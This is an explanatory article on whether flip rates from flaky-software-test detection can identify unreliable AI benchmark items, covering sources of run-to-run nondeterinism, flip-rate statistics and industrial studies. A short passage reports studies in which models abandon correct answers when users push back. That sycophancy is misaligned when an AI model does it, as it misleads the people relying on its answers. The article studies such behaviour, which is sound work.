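# Can flip rates find unreliable items in AI benchmarks? What carries over from flaky-test detection

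## Flaky tests, benchmark items and repeated runs

A flaky test is a software test that can both pass and fail on the same code. Software teams can look for flaky tests with little effort by counting how often each test's result changed in past runs. AI developers have similar records. They measure language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring each one, and they rerun a benchmark when a new model comes out. Some of those questions have a wrong answer in the key or a scoring rule that rejects good work. Checking them by hand is slow, so counting how often each question's result changed is an attractive shortcut.

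### Flaky tests in software

Programmers change a large program in small recorded steps called commits. Any commit can break a feature that used to work, so teams keep regression tests, which are short programs that check existing features and report a pass or a fail. Under continuous integration, programmers frequently merge their commits into a shared copy of the code, and a server builds the program and reruns the tests each time. If a test passed before the commit and fails after it, they naturally conclude that the commit broke something.

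Flaky tests undermine this reasoning because they sometimes fail regardless of what the commit changed. Timeouts are a common cause. At the software company SAP, every system test for the HANA database has a time limit, so that a hung test does not occupy a server for hours. If the limit is ten minutes, a test that normally takes eight might need eleven on a busy server. The test framework then stops it and records a failure, although nothing is wrong with the database. Berndt, Baltes and Bach (2024), in *Taming Timeout Flakiness*, ran several hundred of these tests repeatedly on unchanged code and traced 70% of the flaky failures to timeouts. HANA developers run the tests before merging a change, and on average 99 out of 100 of those runs contain flaky failures. SAP reruns each failing test three times and generally accepts the change if one rerun passes.

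Berndt and colleagues call a test flaky if it fails at least once but fewer than *n* times in *n* runs on the same code. They acknowledge that this definition is weak because the label depends on the number of runs. No test can be labelled flaky after a single run, and practically every test is after enough runs. They therefore also record the failure rate, the share of runs that failed.

The clearest waste is waiting time. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) collected builds, meaning complete automated runs of a project's workflow, from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Of 52,610 builds that developers reran, about 68% had a different outcome with no change to the code. Developers mostly rerun builds they already distrust, so the share among all builds must be far lower. Rerun builds took 19 hours on average to reach a final result, compared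 with 0.3 hours for builds that weren't rerun. About 29% of the flaky builds needed two or more reruns before the outcome changed.

Flaky tests also take up developers' time. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer, 2025) cites an industrial case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a figure of at least 2.5% of productive time for everything developers do about them.

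Flaky tests also erode developers' trust in testing. Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* and warn that developers who stop trusting their tests go on to merge code with real failures. Ignoring flaky tests is risky too, because the flakiness can come from a bug in the product. According to an engineer's reply on the Google testing blog, one team there looked at stable tests that had turned flaky after a code change the team could identify, and in one case out of six the cause was a product bug.

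### From item to score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its scoring rule. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". For the simplest items, the evaluator sends the model a prompt, the model returns a response, and a grader scores it, usually as a pass or a fail. The grader may be an answer key, a set of software tests, or a second model applying written criteria.

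Items for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, have more parts that can vary. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used agent benchmark, the model receives a bug report from a real Python project along with the project's code. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code through a program called the harness, which carries out each command and returns the output. The grader then runs the project's own tests, and the attempt passes only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. An item like this can therefore also contain flaky tests in the ordinary software sense.

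### Why identical requests get different results

The first source of variation is deliberate. A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is sampling. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the draw favours the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

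| Next move | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and does something else in the rest. Its choice becomes part of the input to the next step, so two runs that differ in one token can end very differently.

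At temperature zero the program always takes the top-scoring token, which removes the random draw. Outputs can still differ between runs, partly because computers round. In arithmetic to four significant figures, 1000 + 0.4 gives 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers together first gives a total of 1001. Running a model involves very long sums of this kind, and the order of addition depends on how the server groups its work.

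Horace He and collaborators explained the main reason for this in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), they say nearly all such services are inconsistent because server load varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with traffic. Batch size can alter the last decimal place of a token's score, which can change the choice when two tokens have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect. Even at temperature zero, a prompt can produce different tokens when it is run alone than when it is run in a batch.

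Prompt caching can also make repeated runs differ, even without batching. A server that uses it stores its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them in later requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token across all ten configurations. For one model, cached and freshly computed runs diverged in 37% of multi-step episodes when the weights had 16-bit precision, and in 83% when the weights were compressed to four bits. On school mathematics questions, some items changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while overall accuracy showed no detectable change.

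Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, found that overall accuracy can also hide changes on individual items in diffusion language models, which refine a text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. One model had the same accuracy on the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande when run on different GPUs, but its correctness on individual items differed in 0.6% of comparisons, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that results on individual items are stable.

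Results change far more between runs on long agent tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of the same coding model on 980 web-development tasks at temperature zero, and 113 of them (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For a second model, 104 of 820 changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the gap. The runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

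Some of this comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building an operating-system kernel. The experiment varied the memory and processing limits while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Under strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a brief jump in memory use made the system kill the job. Without limits, the figure was 0.5%, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher. This closely resembles the SAP timeout, but generous limits also let the model try more resource-intensive approaches that strict limits rule out, so part of the gain reflects an easier test. Anthropic also reports seeing pass rates vary with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally.

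Benchmark maintainers have started to respond. Terminal-Bench 4.0 recalibrates time, processor and memory limits using the method Anthropic proposed, and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Other changes are slow and unintended. Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* that a task's environment drifts after release as the outside software it depends on changes.

Finally, the grader can vary. An answer key always gives the same result for the same response, but a model acting as grader is itself subject to sampling and rounding, so it can pass a response in one run and fail the same response in another. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of such graders.

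### Ten attempts at one item

A model therefore has a pass probability, *p*, on each item, and it makes little sense to call it simply able or unable to solve one. *p* is the chance that a given version of the model passes a given item in one attempt. If a version passes an item in seven of ten attempts, the best estimate of *p* is 0.7, but this estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

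If the evaluator had stopped after the first attempt, the record would hold only a single-draw score, one pass or one fail. That score could not distinguish an item with *p* = 0.7 from one with *p* = 0.99. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run an agent exactly once per task.

In their own data, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks (the difference) gave mixed results. The same subtraction gives 27% for Devstral-2, a stronger model running in a different harness. All of these tasks would count as flaky under the definition that Berndt and colleagues use for software tests. But mixed results alone do not show that an item is faulty. They may come from an unreliable item, whose score fails to track the quality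 of the response, or from a borderline item, which scores responses soundly but is near the limit of what the model can do.

### One version many times, or many versions once

Ten results for an item can form one of two kinds of history. In a fixed-version history, one model version attempts the item ten times. Its pass probability stays the same as long as the environment and grader don't change, so any change from pass to fail is due to chance. In a changing-version history, ten successive versions attempt the item once each. Each version has its own pass probability, so a change in the result may reflect a real difference between the models.

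Real improvement and chance can produce the same record, such as a fail followed by a pass. If the older version passes with probability 0.2 and the newer one with probability 0.9, this record occurs 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and reflects real improvement. If both versions pass with probability 0.5, the same record still occurs 25% of the time, though neither is better than the other.

The expense of reruns pushes evaluators towards the second kind of history. A developer who tests each new model builds up a changing-version history anyway, whereas a fixed-version history needs extra runs just to check whether a result repeats. The study by Bjarnason and colleagues took 60,000 attempts and more than 25 billion tokens. Software histories also span changing code, but a commit is usually a small edit that leaves most of the program alone, while a new model version can respond differently to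 every item in the benchmark.

It is not always obvious which kind of history one has. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can update a model or change its serving software. The name customers use may stay the same. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it supplies a field called system_fingerprint to help track such changes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that performance differs between providers even when the weights are public and identical, which is consistent with different prompt templates, compression and serving software. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Ten results under one model name may therefore come from several systems that behave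 differently.

Can the flip rate that software teams use to find flaky tests also find unreliable benchmark items? The flip rate is the number of changes between consecutive results divided by the number of consecutive pairs. Suppose an evaluator has a run history for every item in a benchmark, mostly single-draw scores from successive model versions, and ranks the items by flip rate. Would the items at the top be the unreliable ones, or would they be borderline items and items on which the models themselves had changed?

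## What a flip rate measures

Write a run history as a string of results, oldest first, with P for a pass and F for a fail. Each change from one result to the next is a flip, so for *n* results

flip rate = number of flips / (n − 1)

*Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (Strandberg, Ostrand and colleagues, 2020) applied this measure to nightly tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network switches and routers, and called it the q-score. In the paper's worked example, a test has eight results and therefore seven consecutive pairs. Four of the pairs differ, so its q-score is 4/7, or 0.57.

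Kowalczyk, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple*, use the flip rate alongside entropy, which depends only on the mix of passes and fails:

entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of results with outcome i, and the sum runs over pass and fail. Entropy is 0 when all the results agree and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half are passes.

| History | Flips | Flip rate | Entropy |
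|---|---|---|---|
| PPPFFF | 1 | 0.2 | 1 bit |
| PFPFPF | 5 | 1.0 | 1 bit |
| PPPPPF | 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 bits |

PPPFFF and PFPFPF have the same entropy because each contains three passes and three failures. To a programmer, though, PPPFFF looks like a test that worked until a commit broke something, while PFPFPF looks flaky. *Flip Rate*, a documentation page for a commercial flaky-test tool, gives the same interpretation of a similar pair of histories. For the same reason, Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023) expected the flip rate to predict flakiness better than entropy in *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data*, but the plain flip rate did slightly worse in their trial.

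### Giving recent flips more weight

If a developer repaired a flaky test last month, its old flips are still in the history and the plain flip rate stays high. Gruber and colleagues therefore give each pair of results a weight that grows towards the present:

weighted flip rate = Σ w(t) d(t) / Σ w(t)

The term d(t) is 1 if results t and t + 1 differ and 0 if they match, and w(t) is the weight of that pair. Equal weights give the plain flip rate. The other schemes tested differ in how fast the weight falls as pairs get older.

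The histories PFPPPP and PPPPFP each have two flips in five pairs, so both have a plain flip rate of 0.4. If the latest pair has a weight of 1 and the earlier pairs, going back in time, have weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25, the score for PFPPPP drops to 0.07 because its flips are old, and the score for PPPPFP rises to 0.85. But the score then depends mostly on very little data, because the latest pair always has more than 60% of the total weight, however long the history is.

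Strandberg and colleagues use a moving window of about 8 to 15 results so that old flips drop out of the score. They note that a score over several months can show that a test was unstable at some point, but not whether it is unstable now.

Entropy is harder to weight in this way. The Apple method computes entropy for each group of runs on the same software version, then averages these values, giving more weight to recent groups. If each version has only one run, as in a benchmark history with one attempt per model version, every group contains a single result and has an entropy of 0.

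### When nothing changes between runs

In a fixed-version history, every attempt has the same pass probability *p*. Suppose the attempts are also independent, so the result of one has no influence on the next. Two consecutive results differ if a pass comes before a fail, which has probability p(1 − p), or if a fail comes before a pass, which has probability (1 − p)p. Every neighbouring pair therefore differs with the same probability, and

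expected flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The expected flip rate has a maximum of 0.5, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.18 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.02 when *p* is 0.99. It is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*, so an item the model nearly always fails has the same expected flip rate as one it nearly always passes. The formula doesn't account for whether the scoring is correct, so an item with a wrong answer key still has a flip rate of zero if the model fails it every time.

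In this setting, the order of the results carries no information about the item. Any particular history with *c* passes in *n* attempts has probability p^c (1 − p)^(n − c), because each pass contributes a factor of *p* and each fail a factor of 1 − *p*, wherever it falls. PPPFFF and PFPFPF both have probability p³(1 − p)³, so getting one instead of the other is no evidence about *p*.

Three passes and three fails can occur in 20 different orders. Two of those orders contain one flip and two contain five, so flip rates of 0.2 and 1.0 each occur by chance in one such history out of ten. The average over all 20 orders is 0.6. For an unchanging model, the flip rate therefore depends on the pass count, plus random noise from the order of the results. The pass count alone gives a better estimate of p(1 − p).

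The order of results is informative when something changes over time. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, separates tests that are flaky because of chance, whose outcomes are independent and have fixed probabilities, from tests that are flaky because some hidden state changes between runs. A test's history can help tell the two apart. With *c* passes in *n* independent attempts, the expected number of flips is 2c(n − c)/n, so ten passes in 20 attempts should give about ten flips. A history of ten fails followed by ten passes has one flip. Only 2 of the 184,756 possible orders have so few, so a lasting change is a much better explanation than luck. With only six results, as in PPPFFF, luck is still quite plausible.

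A test can also flip more often than it would if its runs were independent. Strandberg and colleagues describe a bug at Westermo that gradually used up a resource, so a test failed only if enough other tests had run before it. The scheduler moved recently failed tests to the front of the next night's run, when the resource was still plentiful and the test was likely to pass. A failure therefore made a pass more likely the next time, which raises the flip rate.

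Software teams keep changing their code, so they use the flip rate to distinguish one lasting break from scattered failures. When an evaluator reruns a single model version, there should be no lasting break.

### Counting every pair of attempts

Since the order is irrelevant for a fixed version, there is no reason to compare only neighbouring results. Any two attempts will do. Among *K* attempts there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and if *c* attempts passed, c(K − c) of those pairs consist of one pass and one fail. The share of pairs that disagree is

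within-version disagreement ≈ 2c(K − c) / (K(K − 1))

The share of all pairs of attempts whose scores differ estimates 2p(1 − p), the chance that two attempts by the same version get different scores, where p is the chance of a pass. For seven passes in ten attempts it is 42/90, or 0.47. It also equals the average flip rate over all possible orders of the same results, which is why three passes in six attempts give 0.6. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) applies the same measure to repeated verdicts by models acting as graders and calls it the per-item flip rate, although the order of the verdicts does not affect it.

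Putting the observed pass rate into 2p(1 − p) gives an estimate that is too low, on average by a factor of (K − 1)/K. For seven passes in ten, it gives 0.42. The error is largest with few attempts, and with only two the estimate averages half the true value. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that adding more questions does not help, because the same bias is present in every one. Using five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, Wang tested the effect on a related estimate of how much the gap between two models varies from question to question. Without a correction for the small number of answers, that estimate was about 70% off even with 2,000 resampled questions.

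With two attempts per task, the average within-version disagreement is pass@2 minus pass^2, in the notation of Bjarnason and colleagues. Pass@2 is the probability that at least one of the two attempts succeeds, and pass^2 is the probability that both do. The same subtraction with five attempts gave the share of tasks with mixed results.

The simplest version needs only two complete runs of the benchmark. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares two runs of 4,116 model-question pairs, of which 221 (5.37%) flipped. According to the paper, if the service connecting to the models had problems during one run, the result would look the same as a higher rate of chance flips. Flips per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the pooled rate describes neither model well.

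Averages over items hide a similar spread. Ayyagari splits the average into the share of items with any disagreement and the average disagreement among those items. In a pilot with 50 prompts and ten runs, the average over all prompts was 6.4%. The grader changed its verdict on 20% of the prompts, and on those prompts two runs disagreed about 32% of the time. The share of items with any disagreement can only grow with more runs, so studies can be compared on it only if they used the same number of runs.

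### How far to trust a short history

The table gives the uncertainty when the version is fixed and the attempts are independent. The standard deviation is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from its expected value.

| Pass probability | Expected flip rate | Runs | Standard deviation, flip rate | Standard deviation, all pairs | Chance of no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 6% |
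| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 61% |

Five runs are close to useless for ranking items by flip rate. For an item with *p* = 0.5, the middle 95% of outcomes spans flip rates from 0 to 1. That range narrows to roughly 0.22 to 0.78 after ten runs and 0.37 to 0.63 after 50.

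Counting all pairs helps most for items near *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.5, the plain flip rate needs 1,226 runs to be as precise as the all-pairs estimate is after 50. At *p* = 0.9 the gain is small, because most of the uncertainty comes from random variation in the number of passes, which no formula can remove.

A history with no flips is weak evidence of stability. If each run passes with probability p, the chance of seeing no flips in n runs is p^n + (1 − p)^n. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses essentially this expression to calculate how many reruns it takes to expose a flaky test. That number can be very large. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports on 62 flaky tests that each ran 10,000 times, and the median test failed about nine times. A test with that failure rate has a 96% chance of passing 50 times in a row,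 and it would need about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of failing at least once.

Any cutoff turns this noise into unstable labels. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) analyses a rule that labels a training question as too hard if a model passes at most a set share of its attempts. A question near the threshold can get this label in one evaluation and not in the next. If the rule labels a question as too hard with probability *q*, two evaluations will label it differently with probability 2q(1 − q). This is the flip formula applied to the label.

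The same thing happens if an evaluator flags every item with a flip rate above 0.3 after ten runs. An item with *p* = 0.9 has an expected flip rate of only 0.18, but this rule flags it about 22% of the time. Two evaluators who each made ten runs would disagree roughly one time in three about whether to flag it.

### Other quantities called "flip rate"

AI researchers use "flip rate" for several different measurements. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asks a model to compare the same two responses 50 times and defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. If 35 verdicts favour one response and 15 favour the other, the flip rate is 30% by this definition and 43% by the all-pairs formula. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% is therefore not directly comparable with Ayyagari's 6.4%, even though both describe repeated verdicts by model graders.

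*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses "champion flip rate" to mean how often a model's most common answer changes between two batches of 50 samples. Many individual answers can change without producing a flip, because the rate compares only the most common answer from each batch.

In other studies, researchers deliberately change the input. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts how often a model's chosen label changes when the prompt does. For one kind of change, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both had flip rates of about 19.5%, but accuracy fell by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano. The flip rate includes switches from one wrong label to another, which would not change an item's score on a pass/fail benchmark.

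Flip rates under argument are even less like the software measure. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with counterarguments to answers they initially got right. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of those answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. These rates measure how easily a model gives in to counterarguments. They exclude changes from wrong to right because they count only answers that were initially correct.

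Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that a single rate for answers changed after a user pushes back does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving up a correct answer. They also replay each conversation without the user's challenge and subtract the changes that occur anyway. The changes that occur without a challenge are the closest thing in their experiment to the chance flips of a repeated benchmark run, but the attempts are not independent, because the model still sees its earlier answer.

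## How run history identifies flaky tests in software

Google runs its tests so often that each one quickly builds up a long history. Micco's *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google* describes about 4.2 million tests, each running 35 times a day on average. Of these executions, 99% pass and 99.8% have the same result as the one before. In a month of results, 84% of the changes from pass to fail came from flaky tests.

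Flips are a useful signal of flakiness at Google mainly because real breakages are uncommon. Almost 16% of the tests were flaky to some degree and only 1.23% ever caught a breakage, a ratio of about 13 to 1, although some tests may belong to both groups. An engineer who knows only that a test has started failing should suspect flakiness first.

Repeated flips are stronger evidence of flakiness. When a commit breaks a feature, the test fails until a programmer repairs the code, so one break and one repair add two flips to the history. A flaky test keeps adding more. *Assessing Transition-based Test Selection Algorithms at Google* (Leong, Singh and colleagues, 2019) covers a month of data with more than 500,000 commits, 5.5 million test targets (units that can each contain several tests) and 4 billion executions. Each target ran about 730 times on average. At that rate, a target that failed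 at random in 1% of runs would flip about 14 times a month.

Leong and colleagues wanted to study genuine changes, so they removed the flaky ones in stages. They first discarded results marked as flaky by either Google's reruns of failing targets or the flakiness oracle, a separate program that looks for further flakiness in the results and reruns. This removed about 80% of the flips. They then dropped every target that still had more than 14 flips, which removed 0.1% of the targets and 51% of the remaining flips. Of the flips removed in this second step, 96% came from targets with flaky runs on record. The researchers treated the remaining 9.8% of the original flips as genuine.

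A Google target with more than 14 flips in a month is therefore very probably flaky. The 96% figure isn't an independent test of the rule, though, because Leong and colleagues picked the cutoff after comparing flip counts with Google's own flakiness records. They also accept that the cutoff may have removed some genuine changes. It also misses flaky tests that flip less often. A test that fails at random once in a month flips twice, as does a test that catches one breakage. The targets that still had flips after the filtering had a median of two.

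Some tests also flip repeatedly for genuine reasons. After removing flaky results, Leong and colleagues compared five simple ways to choose which tests to run after a commit. For commits that definitely caused a genuine change, the best method was to favour the tests with the most recent flips, so a test that had flipped genuinely was more likely to do so again. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) reports a similar overlap in the Chromium browser project, where 87.9% of flaky tests had flaked before, but so had some tests that revealed real faults.

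### Scoring each test at Apple and BMW

*Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple* describes a service that uses run history to rank tests by flakiness, with scores based on flip rate and entropy. For the tests of two large services, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with human judgement, and engineers used the scores to find and confirm two causes of flakiness. The models reduced flakiness by 44% with less than 1% loss in fault detection. The fault-detection figure matters as much as the reduction in flakiness, because a team could eliminate flakiness by deleting every test that ever flipped.

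Gruber and colleagues ran a harder trial at the carmaker BMW, on a project with more than 10 million lines of C and C++ and over 45,000 tests. They collected 100 flaky and 100 non-flaky cases, each consisting of one test at one point in time. Most non-flaky tests always pass, so counting flips would easily separate them from flaky tests. The researchers therefore searched by hand for non-flaky tests that had both passes and failures because a recent change had broken something (a regression). These made up 85 of the 100 non-flaky cases. The other 15 had always passed or always failed.

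Eighteen tests appear in the data on two dates, and 16 of them were flaky on only one of those dates, which supports giving recent flips more weight.

BMW's dashboard of test results already listed a test as flaky if it had failed at least once in its last 400 builds but never five times in a row. Like the flip rate, this rule of thumb treats scattered failures as the sign of flakiness.

Gruber and colleagues compared this rule with several scores. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are flaky, and recall is the share of flaky cases that the method flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The weighted flip rate in the table uses weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, starting with the latest pair.

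| Information used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW's rule of thumb | 60.3% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Plain flip rate | 68.1% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Entropy | 70.5% | 61.0% | 65.3% |
| Weighted flip rate | 79.1% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Weighted flip rate and test durations | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Weighted flip rate and all code-change data | 93.1% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Weighted flip rate and two code-change counts | 95.2% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

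Methods that use only passes and fails score poorly. Half of the 200 cases are flaky, so flagging every case would give 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. The plain flip rate has a lower F1 than that, and the weighted flip rate's is only slightly higher.

F1 slightly favors BMW's rule over the flip rates here, because it rewards methods that flag more cases. The precision and recall figures imply that the rule wrongly flagged about 50 of the 100 non-flaky cases, compared with about 27 for the plain flip rate and 16 for the weighted one. The plain flip rate missed 42 flaky cases and the weighted one missed 39, compared with 24 for the rule. So a flip rate contains information about flakiness, but not enough to separate flaky tests from tests that a regression had recently broken.

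The cutoff that worked best for the plain flip rate was also very low, at about 0.01, or one flip in every 100 pairs of consecutive runs. Measuring a rate that low takes a long history. Gruber and colleagues used up to three months of results for each case, up to a maximum of 10,000 runs.

The researchers also tried Apple's weighting scheme on the BMW data, where its F1 was only 66.9%. This is compatible with Apple's near-perfect rankings. The BMW histories had a single result for each software version, while Apple's method is designed for several, and the researchers had chosen most of the non-flaky cases because they were difficult.

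### Which changes could have caused the flip

Suppose a test passes, a programmer fixes a typo in a README file, and the test then fails. The edit can't have broken the program, so the failure is almost certainly flaky. If the programmer had rewritten 200 source files, the same failure could easily be a regression. The run history in both cases is a pass followed by a fail, so no formula that uses only the history can distinguish them.

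This is why code-change data helped so much at BMW. Gruber and colleagues gave a standard machine-learning classifier the weighted flip rate and 125 simple facts about recent changes, such as how many files of each type programmers had edited in the last 3, 14 and 54 days, but not the contents of the files. F1 rose from 68.8% to 92.4%. It reached 95.5% when they kept only the flip rate, the number of files in the current pull request (a set of changes that a programmer proposes to merge) and the number of changes to C++ files in the last 54 days. That version missed about four flaky cases and wrongly flagged about five non-flaky ones.

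Test durations also helped, though less. Flaky failures tended to take longer than failures from regressions, probably because many of them were timeouts. Durations didn't improve the classifier once it had the code-change data.

Part of the improvement is hard to interpret. The classifier was more likely to label a test flaky when the pull request was small, as the README example would suggest. But it was also more likely to do so when there had been many C++ changes over 54 days, which is surprising because more changes mean more chances of a regression. Gruber and colleagues suggest that this count identifies the parts of the project that use a lot of C++, where tests have more ways to become flaky. If they are right, some of the improvement comes from information about where flaky tests are common in this particular project.

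The choice of cases may also have helped. The researchers picked most of the non-flaky cases because of a recent regression, and regressions may tend to follow larger changes. Pull request size could therefore separate these 200 cases better than it would separate tests in everyday use. The researchers also selected the two counts using the same 200 cases for which they report the 95.5%, so the 92.4% from the full dataset is the safer figure.

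The trial's even split between flaky and non-flaky cases is also unrealistic. Suppose 4% of 10,000 tests are flaky and the classifier makes errors at the same rates as in the trial. It would flag 384 of the 400 flaky tests, but also about 480 of the 9,600 non-flaky ones, so more than half its warnings would be false. Most non-flaky tests never flip, which makes them much easier to classify than the ones in the trial, so the classifier should do better in practice, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

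All of the BMW data came from a single project, and Gruber and colleagues couldn't repeat the trial on public collections of flaky tests because those don't include run histories. This is a serious limit, judging by results for a different kind of detector, which tries to recognise flaky tests from their source code alone. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one such detector and tried it on 54,468 tests from 57 projects. Its F1 on flaky tests was 0.75 when it had trained on other tests from the same projects, but 0.04 when the projects were new to it.

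The BMW classifier uses run history and change counts, so it may not fail in the same way. Gültekin and colleagues argue for moving towards evidence from test runs, because flakiness depends on what happens during a run. In one example, a test of a cryptocurrency exchange failed 44 times and passed 3 times on the same commit. It was waiting for prices from a live service that sometimes responded too slowly, which nobody could have known from reading the test. They want researchers to predict whether a particular failure is flaky, and how likely a test is to fail in a given environment, rather than label the test permanently.

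A more direct way to use code changes is to check whether the failing test ran any of the changed code. *DeFlaker* (Bell, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that records which of the latest changes each test runs. If a test that passed before now fails without running any of them, the tool marks the failure as flaky. On past versions of a set of projects, it found 1,874 flaky tests among 4,846 failures, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. It caught 95.5% of confirmed flaky tests, compared with 23% for the rerun feature of Maven, a common build tool for Java.

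DeFlaker needs only two results, a pass and then a fail, because it also tracks which code changed between them. It can't identify a flaky test that runs any of the changed code, because the change might have caused the failure. Recording exactly which code each test runs also takes a lot of computation for a very large program.

### What "without reruns" means

Rerunning failed tests is the usual way to find flaky ones, but it takes a lot of computing time. According to figures that Gültekin and colleagues cite, SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day rerunning tests to handle flaky failures, and that covers only the checks before merging to the main branch of its HANA database. Many researchers therefore advertise methods that work "without reruns", though they use the phrase to mean different things.

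The BMW classifier needs no repeated runs to make a prediction. Its histories contain one result per software version, and Gruber and colleagues excluded any reruns. They left out the runs that BMW makes only to look for flaky tests, and when a test failed and then passed on a rerun, they recorded a failure.

Apple's method also needs no extra runs, but it assumes that the existing history contains several runs on each version. This is much stronger evidence. If a test both passes and fails on the same version, no code change can explain the difference, so the history gives the same information as a rerun. Gruber and colleagues doubt that many companies have such histories, because teams see little value in testing again when nothing has changed.

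SAP's researchers looked for a way to make fewer reruns. An, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*, start from the fact that the same flaky failure tends to come back with the same error message. One HANA test failed in 54 test runs over six months, and 52 of those failures came from the same database connection problem. Their system works as follows:

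1. When a test fails, the system collects the error message and the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. It replaces numbers such as IP addresses with a placeholder, so that two failures with the same cause will match.
2. If the same symptoms have appeared in earlier flaky failures, the system classifies the new failure as flaky and skips the reruns.
3. Otherwise it makes SAP's usual three reruns. If the failure proves to be flaky, the system stores its symptoms for next time.

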